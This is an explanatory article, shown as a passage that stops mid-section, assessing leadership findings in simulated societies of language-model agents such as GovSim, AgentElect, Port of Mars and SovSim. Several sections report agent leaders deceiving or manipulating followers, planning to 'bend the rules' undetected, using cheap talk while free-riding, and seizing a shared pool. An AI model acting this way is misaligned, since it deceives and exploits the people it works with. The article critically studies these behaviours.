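# How reliable are findings about leaders in simulated societies of language-model agents?

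## How leadership is built and measured in a simulated agent society

An agent society is a computer simulation in which several agents, each driven by a large language model, interact over many turns. A language model only continues text, so software gives each agent a name, a memory, a list of permitted actions, and a world in which those actions have consequences. Since 2023, researchers have used these societies to study how news spreads, how groups share scarce resources and, more recently, what happens when one agent has authority over the others.

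Some of these studies report that leaders hold on to office, reward allies or deplete a shared resource. Others report that a leader keeps a group from ruining itself. Both are leadership findings, meaning claims about how agents with authority behave or how having a leader affects the group. It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript alone why a simulated leader clings to office or shares fairly. The behaviour may come from the model's training, a sentence in the prompt that describes the leader as ambitious, an election rule that makes removal hard, what the memory software retrieved, or chance in a single simulation.

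### One turn, step by step

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether language-model agents can share a resource without destroying it. Several later leadership studies use versions of GovSim, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) built on it as recently as September 2026. In one GovSim scenario, five agents fish the same lake. In January, for example, the agent named John decides how much to catch.

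The software first assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the model. The prompt opens with standing rules, which serve as a system prompt. They state that John is a fisherman, that four others fish the same lake, that each ton of fish earns a thousand dollars, and that every fisher wants to optimise his income over many months. The prompt may then give the agent a persona (a character, motive or background), a role (a position in the group), or both. GovSim's ordinary fishers have almost no persona, because Piatti and colleagues did not want to nudge the models towards greed or cooperation. The date, some of John's memories and the task follow. The task is to choose a catch between 0 and 100 tons and put the figure after the word "Answer".

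The model returns text, and a program extracts the number of tons the agent wants to catch. All five fishers choose at the same time, so none can react to another's catch. If they ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish ton by ton at random. It then subtracts the catch, doubles the remaining fish up to a ceiling of 100 tons, and logs the result. The agents then meet in a group chat, where a moderator called the "Mayor", who has no governing power, reports what each of them caught. Each agent notes what it needs to remember from the conversation, and the note may appear in a later prompt.

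Whether it does turn up depends on the memory software. GovSim adapted its agents from Smallville, the simulated town that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, described. There, every observation goes into a long list, and a score picks the entries that will fit into the next prompt. The score adds three numbers, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- recency, which shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory;
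- importance, which the model rates from 1 to 10 when the memory first enters the list;
- relevance, the similarity between the memory and the present situation.

If a leader's broken promise scores low on these, it never reaches the voter's prompt, and the voter re-elects the leader without that information.

Researchers make an agent a leader by editing text, code or both. Text can tell the other agents who leads them. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), which builds on GovSim, puts the leader's name and agenda into every agent's prompt. Code can make decisions binding. In the simulated town of *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a 70 per cent vote changes the rules. If a leader's authority exists only in text, the other agents can ignore it without penalty, so their obedience needs explaining.

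*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes all such simulations as an environment, a set of agents and a set of rules. Each agent is a function that maps an incoming message and the current state to an action. Roughly speaking, the researcher supplies nearly everything except this function, which comes from the language model.

### The arithmetic of the lake

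GovSim is a common-pool resource game in which players draw on a shared stock that regrows unless the group takes too much. In the fishing version, five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. When the lake is full, they can take 50 tons a month, ten each, because the remaining 50 tons double and refill it. At that rate, each fisher lands 120 tons over the twelve-month simulation.

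Suppose each of the five fishers takes 12 tons a month instead. The first month's catch of 60 tons leaves 40 in the lake, which double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the fishers ask for 60 tons, but the lake holds only 40, so they empty it. Each has caught 32 tons on average instead of 120.

In general the largest harmless catch is

$$f(t)=\max\{x : g\,(h(t)-x)\ge h(t)\},$$

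where $h(t)$ is the stock in month $t$ and $g$ is the growth factor. With $g=2$ this comes to half of whatever the lake holds, so a lake that is down to 80 tons supports eight tons each. Below 5 tons the resource collapses for good.

From the log Piatti and colleagues compute several metrics. Survival time counts the months before collapse, and survival rate is the share of simulations that reach month twelve. Efficiency compares the total catch with the best possible one. Over-usage is the percentage of catches above the sustainable level. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

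$$e = 1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i-R_j|}{2n\sum_i R_i},$$

where $R_i$ is what agent $i$ has caught and $n$ is the number of agents.

The choice of metric matters once a group has a leader. Suppose Emma leads the five, takes 30 tons a month and limits the others to five each. The total is still 50, so the lake refills, survival is perfect and efficiency is 100 per cent, but equality falls to $1-200/500=0.6$. Emma would look like a success in a study that reported only survival. If the others keep taking ten each while she takes 30, the lake drops to 60 tons and is empty a month later.

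### Four behaviours and their rival explanations

**Entrenchment** means that a leader keeps office for longer than performance or chance would explain. Researchers can measure it by counting consecutive terms and comparing the count with what chance would produce. If five candidates are equally likely to win each election, an incumbent will win three more in a row by chance one time in 125. Performance is harder to rule out, since voters who re-elect a leader under whom the lake stayed full may be rewarding results. The cleanest test is to run the incumbent against a challenger with the same record. Researchers also have to check the voting procedure, because a model may tend to pick the first name on a list or repeat an earlier vote stored in its memory.

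**Favouritism** means that a leader treats some agents better for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as a shared underlying model or a private deal. It shows up as a difference in what the leader gives to agents who behaved alike, though the obvious alternative explanation is that their behaviour differed. In *Project Sid*, a set of simulations inside the video game Minecraft, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) gave a chef agent a limited supply of food and placed it among four hungry characters whose feelings towards the chef differed. Over six repeats, the chef selectively fed the characters it thought valued it most. Whether this is favouritism depends on whether friendliness counts as conduct, which a study has to decide before measuring it. In standard GovSim, a leader cannot favour agents that share its model, because all five agents run on instances of the same model, as *Reproducibility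 Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes.

**Exploitation** means that a leader uses authority to take more than a fair or sustainable share. Incompetence can produce the same log. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch in isolation, the models picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time, and accuracy on this test closely tracked survival in the full simulation ($R^2=0.92$). A leader who overfishes may therefore have miscalculated. The persona written into the prompt is another possible explanation. In a further experiment, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a settled group of four, with a prompt saying that it did not care whether any fish remained and was willing to break rules. Equality, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 94.4 to 71.7. That result measures how well the group withstands a greedy member, not whether the model would turn greedy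 unprompted. The right comparison for a leader is the same agent with the same prompt but no office.

**Benevolence** means that a leader gives up available private gain to benefit the group. A leader whom the rules limit to ten tons gives up nothing by taking ten. Restraint can also be caution that helps nobody. OpenAI's GPT-4o kept the fish stock from collapsing in every run, but each fisher caught only 71 tons of a possible 120. A test of benevolence also has to rule out the effect of instructions. One added sentence, telling agents how large a catch would shrink the stock if everyone took that much, lengthened survival by an average of four months across the models tested, so a leader who shares after reading such a sentence may only be following advice.

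### Runs, seeds, baselines and ablations

A hypothetical study illustrates the remaining terms. A researcher makes one of the five fishers a steward who can cap everyone's catch, then simulates twelve months. One complete simulation is called a run. The run is the independent unit of evidence, rather than each of its sixty catch decisions, because February's choices depend on January's and the agents talk to one another. The researcher therefore does twenty runs, and the lake survives in fourteen.

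Each run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as who gets the last ton when demand exceeds supply. (Many studies use "seed" to mean a repeated run.) With language models, a seed does not remove all randomness. Piatti and colleagues used five seeds and set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero, but they warn that some randomness remains in the computing routines and the companies' servers.

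Fourteen out of twenty means little without a baseline, or comparison condition. In the same village without a steward, the lake survives in eight runs, so the steward seems to help. However, the steward's prompt also contained the sentence "You care about this village." When the researcher deletes that sentence, changes nothing else and makes another twenty runs, the lake survives in nine. This is an ablation, a rerun with one component removed or changed to see whether the result depends on it. It suggests that most of the apparent benefit of leadership came from that one sentence. In a real ablation in GovSim, Piatti and colleagues took away the agents' ability to talk, and overuse of the resource rose by 22 per cent.

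Baselines can be wrong because of simple reporting errors. Piatti and colleagues state that they ran the newcomer experiment with GPT-4o. For the lake, their appendix compares a mean gain of 81 tons in the newcomer runs with a default of 108.8, but elsewhere they give 108.8 as the default for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's default was 71.4. Either the baseline or the model's name must be wrong. If it is the baseline, the newcomer runs had a larger mean catch than the default runs, whereas the printed comparison shows a smaller one.

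### How far a result reaches

The same log can support narrow or broad claims. The narrowest is about the simulation itself, for example that the lake survived in all five runs with these prompts, these rules and this model. A broader claim is that the model tends to behave this way when its surroundings change. A claim about AI leaders in general has to hold for other models, for settings where the authority is real, and for other scaffolds (the software around the model, which covers memory, turn order, tools, summaries and output format).

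GovSim shows how easily inferring an agent's disposition from its behavior in a simulation can fail. Besides the lake, it has scenarios with sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a river, and all three have the same underlying mathematics. The figures below are the number of runs, out of five, in which the resource lasted the full twelve months.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
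| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake may be easier because it involves one quantity, fish, while the other scenarios involve two. Whatever the reason, anyone who predicted GPT-4-turbo's shepherding from its fishing alone would have been badly wrong. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the gap between scenarios is a reason to be cautious about any study that uses a single cover story.

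Generalising from the laboratory to real authority is also difficult because a language model may recognise a test and adapt its output, whereas participants in human experiments usually do not know what the experiment is for. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to using agents as stand-ins for people, but it applies equally to a model that shares its fish in a game that is obviously about sharing.

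### Elections and laws in Smallville and Project Sid

Politics entered the field through an experiment on how information spreads. Park and colleagues wrote a one-paragraph description of each of Smallville's 25 agents and ran the town on GPT-3.5-turbo. One agent, Sam Moore, tells an acquaintance at the grocery store that he is running for mayor, and soon the town is discussing it. The paper describes this candidacy, but not a mayor's conduct in office. Its sample conversations are inconsistent, with an agent named Tom calling Sam out of touch in one and praising his work for the community in another. Users could also prompt an agent to run. When a user posing as John Lin's "inner voice" told him that he was going to run against Sam, John decided to run and told his wife and son. Someone who read only the family conversation might think the idea was John's own.

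How widely such news spreads depends on how the simulation is set up. In Smallville's best-known result, 13 of the 25 agents heard about a Valentine's Day party and five came. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reconstructed the spread using a DeepSeek model and an assumed network of acquaintances. The invitation reached about seven agents when each had four acquaintances, 11.4 when each had about six, and about 19 when each had ten. The number of agents who hear about a candidate would presumably vary in the same way. Later researchers have also altered Smallville itself. *Infected Smallville* (2025) ran it on GPT-4.1-mini and changed how agents decide to start a conversation, so two results from "Smallville" may come from different versions of the simulation.

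Ahn and colleagues put 25 taxpayers, three "influencers" and an election manager into a Minecraft world for twenty minutes, under a constitution that taxed 20 per cent of each agent's inventory. Every two minutes the agents had twenty seconds to pay into community chests, with no police to enforce payment. After five minutes, taxpayers and influencers gave their opinions of the constitution. The election manager, also a language-model agent, turned these into amendments, the taxpayers voted, and the amended constitution took effect at ten minutes. Before the change, agents paid roughly the legal 20 per cent whether the influencers were for or against the tax. Afterwards, payments moved in the direction the influencers favoured. In one anti-tax run, the legal rate fell to between 5 and 10 per cent and average payments fell to 9 per cent.

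The design has strengths. Payments stayed flat when the constitution was frozen, which suggests that the law, not the campaigning, was the direct cause. When the social, goal and grounding modules were removed from the agents, payments rose under both kinds of influencer. Each condition had four runs.

The prompts published by Ahn and colleagues limit what the experiment can show. One anti-tax influencer is a "community leader" whose persona says that the rate "should be around 5-10%", the same range that the amended law adopted. The experiment is decent evidence that an opinion written into a few agents can become law through discussion and a vote, and then change what the other agents pay. It is not evidence that the agents would have wanted lower taxes unprompted. No agent holds elected office. The election manager has the most power because it drafts the amendments, but it is instructed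 to reflect all opinions, and that instruction is the same in every condition. Ahn and colleagues concede that agents built on models trained on human knowledge cannot show a democratic system emerging from nothing.

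## Elected leaders whose motives are written into the prompt

Faulkner and colleagues added elected leaders to the GovSim fishing village in a framework they call AgentElect. They report that groups with elected leaders scored 55.4 per cent higher on social welfare than groups without a leader, and their lakes lasted 128.6 per cent longer. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Self-Organizing Leadership*, an abstract in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes the same claim without the figures.

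In AgentElect, each candidate's prompt tells it either to care about the other fishers or to try to beat them. The study therefore shows how much of a finding about leaders can come from the persona in the prompt.

### An election in the fishing village

Eight agents fish a lake of up to 100 tons for six months. In GovSim the remaining stock always doubled, but here the program draws a growth factor between 1 and 3 each month, so in a bad month the lake barely recovers. A month runs roughly as follows:

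1. Every candidate writes an agenda covering its principles, fishing quotas and approach to enforcement.
2. The ordinary fishers read the agendas, vote and explain their votes.
3. The software puts the winner's name and agenda into every agent's prompt.
4. All eight agents choose a catch.
5. The leader reports what everyone caught, and the group discusses it in up to 50 messages.
6. Each agent reflects on the month and stores its conclusions. Later prompts contain ten memories, which the software picks by date and by phase of the game.

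Candidates often promise penalties for overfishing, but Faulkner and colleagues leave the enforcement of group rules to future work. A leader in AgentElect can therefore only persuade the other agents not to overfish.

The candidates' personas use Social Value Orientation (SVO), a psychological measure of how much a person cares about other people's outcomes compared with their own. It expresses this concern as an angle. In symbols, an agent with angle $\theta$ values an outcome at

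$$U_i=\cos\theta\;R_i+\sin\theta\;\bar R_{-i},$$

where $R_i$ is its own reward and $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others. At 0 degrees only its own reward counts, and at 45 degrees both count equally. One sample prompt gives a prosocial leader an angle of 25.1 degrees, at which a ton of fish for the average neighbour is worth a little under half a ton of its own. At a negative angle the agent gains from other people's losses.

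The prompt gives the model the angle, the name of the category and a definition in words, so the model calculates none of this itself. The prompt describes an altruistic individual as someone who "will sacrifice their own outcomes to benefit someone else", which is almost the definition of benevolence. It also says that SVO will define the leader's personality, motivations and actions, and that the voters must not learn the angle.

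Faulkner and colleagues compared eight kinds of group. Three of them hold elections among four candidates:

- Balanced groups have one candidate of each type: altruistic, prosocial, individualistic and competitive.
- Lean Altruistic groups have an altruist, two prosocials and an individualist.
- Lean Competitive groups have a competitive candidate, two individualists and a prosocial.

Four more kinds of group have a fixed leader, one kind for each persona, and the last kind has no leader. Each kind ran with ten seeds under each of two prompts about honesty, on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 480 runs. Another 160 runs with GPT-4.1 and groups of 20 agents bring the total to 640.

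### How much the persona decides

The persona's effect is clearest in the fixed-leader groups, because only one agent's character changes between them. These are the averages for GPT-4o with eight agents and the prompt that asks for honesty.

| Fixed leader | SVO angle | Leader's catch per month (tons) | Group welfare | Months survived (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 57.15° to 90° | 3.02 | 181.90 | 5.2 |
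| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 4.90 | 220.62 | 5.8 |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | 9.12 | 165.10 | 3.2 |
| Competitive | −45° to −12.04° | 34.73 | 101.20 | 1.1 |
| No leader | | | 118.09 | 1.9 |

The welfare score appears to be the group's total catch, since a group that empties the lake in the first month scores exactly 100. Groups with a competitive leader score lower than groups with no leader. Replacing the competitive persona with the prosocial one adds about 119 points, roughly twice the gap between elected groups (178.55) and leaderless ones.

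When the lake is full and growth is average, eight agents can each catch up to 6.25 tons and the lake will still refill. The prosocial and altruistic leaders stay below this limit, while the competitive leader takes more than five times as much.

The leaders' language also matches their personas. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified each leader's messages as cooperative or not. Prosocial leaders scored 0.71 and altruists 0.74, compared with 0.36 for competitive leaders and 0.39 for individualists. Other models largely agreed with these classifications, so the measure seems sound. These scores show that the model can keep up a character in both speech and action, but they don't show how it would lead without an assigned persona.

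A leader's own restraint cannot fully explain these results. A fixed prosocial leader is only one of eight fishers, and dividing the group's total catch by its months of survival suggests that the other seven took about 4.7 tons each a month, whereas agents in leaderless groups took nearly 8. The followers have no persona, so the leader, or some text that comes with the leader, must have changed their behaviour. This is the best evidence in AgentElect that leadership has any effect.

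Results for the individualistic leader hint at which part of leadership helps a group, because that leader's prompt describes it as concerned only with its own outcomes. Under the honesty prompt, groups with such a leader beat leaderless groups by 47 points with GPT-4o and 107 with Gemini, but by less than one point with GPT-4.1. When the prompt permitted deception, the advantage was about 6 points with GPT-4o and 4 with Gemini, and with GPT-4.1 the leaderless groups did better. So a leader can sometimes help a group without being told to care about it, but not dependably.

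### Elected groups have different members

In the main comparison, the elected and leaderless groups differ in their members as well as in whether they have a leader. The leaderless groups contain only neutral fishers. In the eight-agent elected groups, half the members are candidates with personas, which shape how they fish whether or not they win. In Balanced groups running on GPT-4o, altruists and prosocials took about 4.7 tons a month on average. Some of the extra survival in elected groups may therefore come from members who would have limited their catch even without a leader.

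The bias does not always run in that direction. Lean Competitive groups contain three self-interested candidates and one prosocial candidate, yet with GPT-4o and the honesty prompt they scored 170.70, well above the 118.09 scored by leaderless groups. This supports Faulkner and colleagues, since adding selfish agents should, if anything, harm the lake. However, a persona may also change how carefully an agent plans, and even the individualists in these groups took only 6.12 tons a month. When the prompt permitted deception, the advantage almost vanished, with Lean Competitive groups scoring 121.85 against 117.50 for leaderless groups and their lake lasting 1.8 months against 1.9.

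Elections also add new text to what the agents read. The prompt for writing an agenda gives every candidate, including the competitive one, the goal of keeping the community alive through sustainable fishing and fair distribution. The resulting agendas often include a specific quota, such as 40 tons divided equally among eight fishers, and the winner's agenda goes to everyone. A written quota might lengthen survival whether or not it came from a leader, much as Piatti and colleagues' one-sentence warning about overfishing did.

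Three further conditions would separate these explanations:

- **The same personas with a random winner.** If these groups do as well as the elected ones, the voters' choice adds nothing.
- **The same personas and the same agenda, but no leader.** The agenda could appear as an anonymous notice, which would isolate the effect of office.
- **A leader without a persona.** Every leader in AgentElect has one, so the study contains no example of a neutral agent in charge.

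Neither the main results nor the appendices report any of these. The appendices contain further tables, the prompts, the method for measuring influence and sample conversations.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) addressed this problem in human teams by repeatedly assigning leaders to groups of followers at random and measuring how the teams performed. If teams consistently do better under a certain leader, whoever the other members are, the leader is plausibly the reason. This would be far easier in a simulation, where a researcher can restart the same eight agents and change only who holds office.

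### Do elections choose better leaders than appointment?

Faulkner and colleagues also report that elected groups beat groups with fixed leaders by 16.7 per cent on welfare and 35.47 per cent on survival time. The average for fixed leaders includes the competitive persona, which ruins the lake almost at once in every setting. With GPT-4o and the honesty prompt, the average is 178.55 for elected leaders and 167.20 for fixed leaders. Without the competitive persona, the fixed average rises to 189.21, which is higher than the elected average.

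Leaving out the worst leader is not entirely fair, though, because a group that received a leader by lottery would sometimes get the competitive one. Faulkner and colleagues argue that elections are valuable because they reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad leader. That is a reasonable argument, and the random-winner condition would test it directly. But the existing comparison cannot support the idea that voting improves on a well-chosen appointment. A fixed prosocial leader does better than the elected average in seven of the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty prompt, though in one of the seven the margin is less than a point.

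Elected groups were also less equal than groups under a fixed prosocial leader, scoring 0.79 on equality against 0.97 with GPT-4o and the honesty prompt. Faulkner and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of personas, because competitive agents take large catches while altruists take very little. Again, the group's membership explains the result at least as well as the election does.

The headline figures also don't match the published tables. Each of the eight combinations has the same number of runs, so the overall averages should equal the averages of the eight tables. Welfare then averages 171.5 with elections and 119.8 without a leader, a gain of 43 per cent rather than the headline 55.4. Survival time rises from 2.98 months to 4.69, a gain of 58 per cent rather than 128.6. Faulkner and colleagues describe their comparison as covering all 640 runs, so it is not clear where the larger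 numbers come from.

The stated uncertainty also looks too small. The elected average for GPT-4o has a margin of ±1.36, but the three populations it combines have margins between ±15 and ±23. Combining those margins in the usual way gives about ±12, which is roughly the size of the elected groups' lead over the fixed-leader average in that setting.

### Honesty, group size and model

The next table gives welfare scores, with months survived in brackets. Agents with an "honest" prompt were asked to be open about their reasoning. Those with a "deceptive" prompt were told to feel free to conceal some of it or to manipulate public information.

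| Setting | No leader | Elected leader | Fixed prosocial leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents, honest | 118 (1.9) | 179 (4.5) | 221 (5.8) |
| GPT-4o, 8 agents, deceptive | 118 (1.9) | 168 (4.1) | 197 (5.2) |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents, honest | 153 (3.5) | 178 (5.4) | 173 (6.0) |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents, deceptive | 127 (3.4) | 133 (3.3) | 166 (5.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents, honest | 114 (5.9) | 213 (5.7) | 224 (6.0) |
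| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents, deceptive | 129 (5.2) | 206 (5.8) | 211 (6.0) |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents, honest | 100 (1.0) | 161 (5.6) | 173 (6.0) |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents, deceptive | 100 (1.0) | 134 (3.1) | 135 (4.0) |

Elected groups have the higher welfare score in every row, but the reason differs by model. With GPT-4o, leaderless groups destroy the lake and elected groups often save it. Gemini's leaderless groups already keep the lake alive for nearly the whole simulation. They score badly because they catch little, and leadership almost doubles the catch without improving survival under the honesty prompt. The finding that leaders prevent collapse is therefore about the two OpenAI models. For Gemini, it would be more accurate to say that leaders helped a cautious group make more use of the lake.

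Permission to deceive hurt GPT-4.1 the most. Its elected groups lost 45 points, and their lakes lasted no longer than those of leaderless groups. This may reflect leaders lying to their followers, but some of the examples are ambiguous. In one, a competitive leader tells the group that 56 tons remain after a month in which the agents asked for 144 tons from a lake that holds 100. Faulkner and colleagues describe this as an attempt to reassure the group falsely, but the leader's report lists every individual catch correctly. The error comes from doubling the stock before subtracting the catch, which a confused agent could do as easily as a dishonest one. Even when a leader does conceal something, the prompt has invited it to, so this doesn't show a tendency to deceive unprompted.

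In the larger groups, with 20 agents, GPT-4.1 and the honesty prompt, the Lean Competitive groups did best, which is the oddest result. Their lakes survived all six months in all ten runs, and they scored 207.13 on welfare, against 159.92 for Balanced groups and 117.10 for Lean Altruistic ones. They also did better than groups with a fixed prosocial leader. The elected eight-agent groups running on GPT-4.1 ranked in the same order, so the ordering is probably not due to group size.

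This does not mean that competitive leaders are good for large groups. With a fixed competitive leader, the same 20-agent village scored only 105.40 and lasted a month and a half. The competitive-leaning populations usually had a prosocial leader, because voters in the 20-agent runs strongly favoured prosocial candidates in every kind of elected group. GPT-4.1's cooperative personas seem to have been too cautious. A full lake can supply 2.5 tons a month to each of 20 fishers, but the prosocial agents in these groups took 1.50. The competitive agent took 6.53, including fish that would otherwise have stayed in the lake. This raised the welfare score, which counts the total catch.

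Altruistic leaders can fail in the opposite way, with the group catching too little. When an eight-agent GPT-4.1 group had a fixed altruistic leader and permission to deceive, the lake survived in every run, but the group caught only 102.90 tons in six months, barely more than it could have taken by emptying the lake on the first day.

### A game in which selfish leaders did better

In another experiment with SVO personas, by contrast, groups survived less often when their leader was more altruistic (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*). The experiment simulates a board game called Port of Mars, in which five settlers maintain a shared base. The base starts with a health of 100 and loses 25 every round, and random events do further damage. Each settler has ten units of time per round to spend on repairs, which restore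 one health per unit, or on personal goals, which earn points. If health reaches zero, everyone loses. Otherwise, the settler with the most points wins.

Slumbers and colleagues gave the five settlers SVO angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees and ran the game for nine rounds on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The most competitive settler spent about three units a round on repairs and the most altruistic about seven. The base survived in 81 per cent of games.

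The researchers then made one settler the leader by changing a line in the prompts, and tried three versions with 50 games each. In one, everybody knew who the leader was; in another, only the leader knew; and in the third, everybody except the leader knew. In all three versions, survival tended to fall as the leader's angle rose, and groups did worst under the settlers at 30 and 60 degrees.

This design fixes the main weakness of AgentElect. Every game has the same five personas and only the leader label moves, so group membership cannot explain the differences between games. The difference in design also explains why the two results do not really contradict each other. Appointing a competitive leader in AgentElect adds a competitive fisher to a group that would otherwise have none, and that fisher can take a third of the lake in a month. In Port of Mars, the competitive settler is present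 whether or not it leads. If it spends three units on repairs instead of seven, the base loses four points of health, and the others can make up the difference.

The leaders also do different jobs. A fishing leader has to persuade people to take less and sends them a written agenda, while a settler leader in Port of Mars has to persuade people to give more and has only a title. Port of Mars has no voting, so it provides little evidence about elections.

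Slumbers and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. A selfish leader may use "cheap talk", urging the others to spend on repairs while spending little itself. An altruistic leader may already be contributing close to its maximum, so making it leader adds nothing. This would explain why altruistic leaders fail to help, but not why they would do harm. The published win rates give an average survival of about 83 per cent when everyone knew who led, and about 67 per cent in each of the other versions. Slumbers and colleagues attribute the higher figure to recognised leadership, but it is barely above the 81 per cent that survived with no leader. Leadership that was not common knowledge seems to have made things worse.

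The evidence for the cheap-talk explanation is weak. Slumbers and colleagues quote a competitive leader who tells the group that survival comes first and then privately decides to "contribute minimally to the port's health". Nearly the same sentence appears in the planning prompt as an example of an acceptable answer. All five settlers see that example, so the leader's competitive persona may still explain why it followed the example, but the wording is not independent evidence of a scheme. A single model call also writes the entire group discussion, given all five personalities, so it composes both the leader's speech and the followers' reactions. Whether a selfish leader could persuade separate agents, each with its own private information, remains untested.

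### What assigned benevolence can show

The best defence of AgentElect is that the persona is a deliberate treatment. An experimenter who wants to know how different kinds of leader affect a group has to create those leaders somehow, and prompting is more exact than searching for naturally selfish models. In *Testing LLM cooperation in Multi-Agent Simulation*, a keynote about this line of research, Jin presents its central question as what happens when personas have to interact and cooperate. On that reading, it is not a flaw that the prompt made the leader prosocial, because the result of interest is how the other agents responded.

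The voters' choices are the strongest result of this kind. Voters had no SVO persona, and nothing required them to prefer one candidate. Altruistic and prosocial candidates still dominated, with three to four votes a month in Balanced groups, while competitive candidates often got none. A statistical test ruled out an even split of votes among the four types. The pattern was not automatic, since individualists were serious contenders in some Gemini runs, particularly when the prompt permitted deception. GPT-4.1 voters favoured prosocials in the early months and gave altruists more support later, which does not look like simple loyalty to an incumbent.

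How impressive this is depends on how hard the choice was. The candidates had to keep their angle secret, but they did not hide their intentions very well. One individualist's agenda lists "Divide and Conquer" among its methods for allocating quotas. Another, which had permission to deceive, includes a plan to "bend the rules in my favor without getting caught". The voters read these agendas. In a sample election, a voter named Noah notes that Jack looks for ways to bend the rules, and votes for Kate, the prosocial candidate. The other three voters choose Julia, the altruist. Voters needed reading comprehension more than political judgement to reject a candidate whose agenda included a plan to cheat. In a harder test, a selfish candidate would write an agenda that looks just like the prosocial one, so that voters had to learn the candidate's motives from the catches.

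Faulkner and colleagues also report a correlation of about 0.85 between vote share and the survival of the lake, which they interpret as a sign of rational voting. But a prosocial persona makes an agent both more electable and more careful with fish, so vote share and survival would rise together even if winning office had no effect on the lake.

Their finding that losing candidates stay influential needs similar care. They measured influence by counting how often other agents mentioned a candidate or nominated it to speak next. In Balanced groups, competitive candidates did not differ significantly from prosocial ones on this measure, even though they did poorly in elections. In one published conversation, an agent accidentally copied out its instructions, which include referring to anyone who has offered a sound plan. Agents may therefore have named one another partly to follow the prompt.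 A mention can also be a complaint, as when Kate singles out Jack for taking ten tons.

AgentElect shows that a model instructed to care about others can do so for six months, even when this lowers its own income, and that neutral agents will usually elect it and often fish less under its leadership. Someone designing a group of agents could use this. But the study never puts a neutral agent in office, so it is not evidence that a model in charge of others will be benevolent or exploitative by default. The competitive leader's 34.73 tons a month came from an agent whose prompt told it to maximise its own outcomes and to enjoy doing better than everyone else.

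## Appointed rulers: what the rules and the wording contribute

Unlike AgentElect, where every leader had a character, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave leaders only powers. In its framework, SovSim (Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation), the leader moves last, sees what everyone else has taken and, in some versions, may take everything that remains. Adding such a leader cut the survival rate of the shared resource by an average of 64.9 per cent across eleven models.

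No prompt in SovSim tells the leader to be greedy or kind, so the leaders are not acting out an assigned personality. The rules of the game, or the wording of those rules, could still explain their behavior.

### Four games over one pool

Four agents share a pool worth $120. Each month they take money out in multiples of $3. The remainder doubles as in GovSim's lake, here up to $120, so the group can take $60 a month, or $15 each, without shrinking the pool. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. An agent that takes $z$ dollars in a month earns

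$$\pi=\frac{z}{3}+\frac{P}{4},$$

where $P$ is what remains after everyone has taken. Agents thus profit both from what they take and from what the group leaves.

The four games differ in who moves when and how much they may take:

- **Equals:** four citizens choose at the same time and may take up to $30 each.
- **Boss:** three workers choose first. The boss sees their choices and then takes up to $30.
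- **King:** three peasants, each limited to $30, choose first. The king may then take everything they left.
- **Lying king:** the king first announces how much the pool holds, truthfully or not. The peasants see only the announcement, and the king again takes last without a limit.

All four agents in a run use the same model, and they cannot talk to one another. Each model played each game five times, for up to twelve months. The table shows how many of the five runs ended with the pool intact. The final column covers the ordinary king game and gives the king's average monthly take as a share of the money the peasants left.

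| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Lying king | King's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 29.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.1% |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 41.9% |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 26.4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100.0% |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 47.5% |
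| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15.2% |

In total, the pool lasted in 52 of 55 runs among equals, 36 with a boss, 15 with a king and 7 with a lying king. Five runs are too few to distinguish a model with two surviving runs from one with three, but the overall decline is large. The 64.9 per cent figure averages relative falls over the three games with a ruler, so o4-mini's drop from two surviving runs to none counts as much as GPT-5's drop from five to none.

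### What a selfish king should do

In the last month, taking another $3 earns the king $1 and reduces his share of the remainder by 75 cents. He gains a net 25 cents each time, so a king who cares only about money takes everything.

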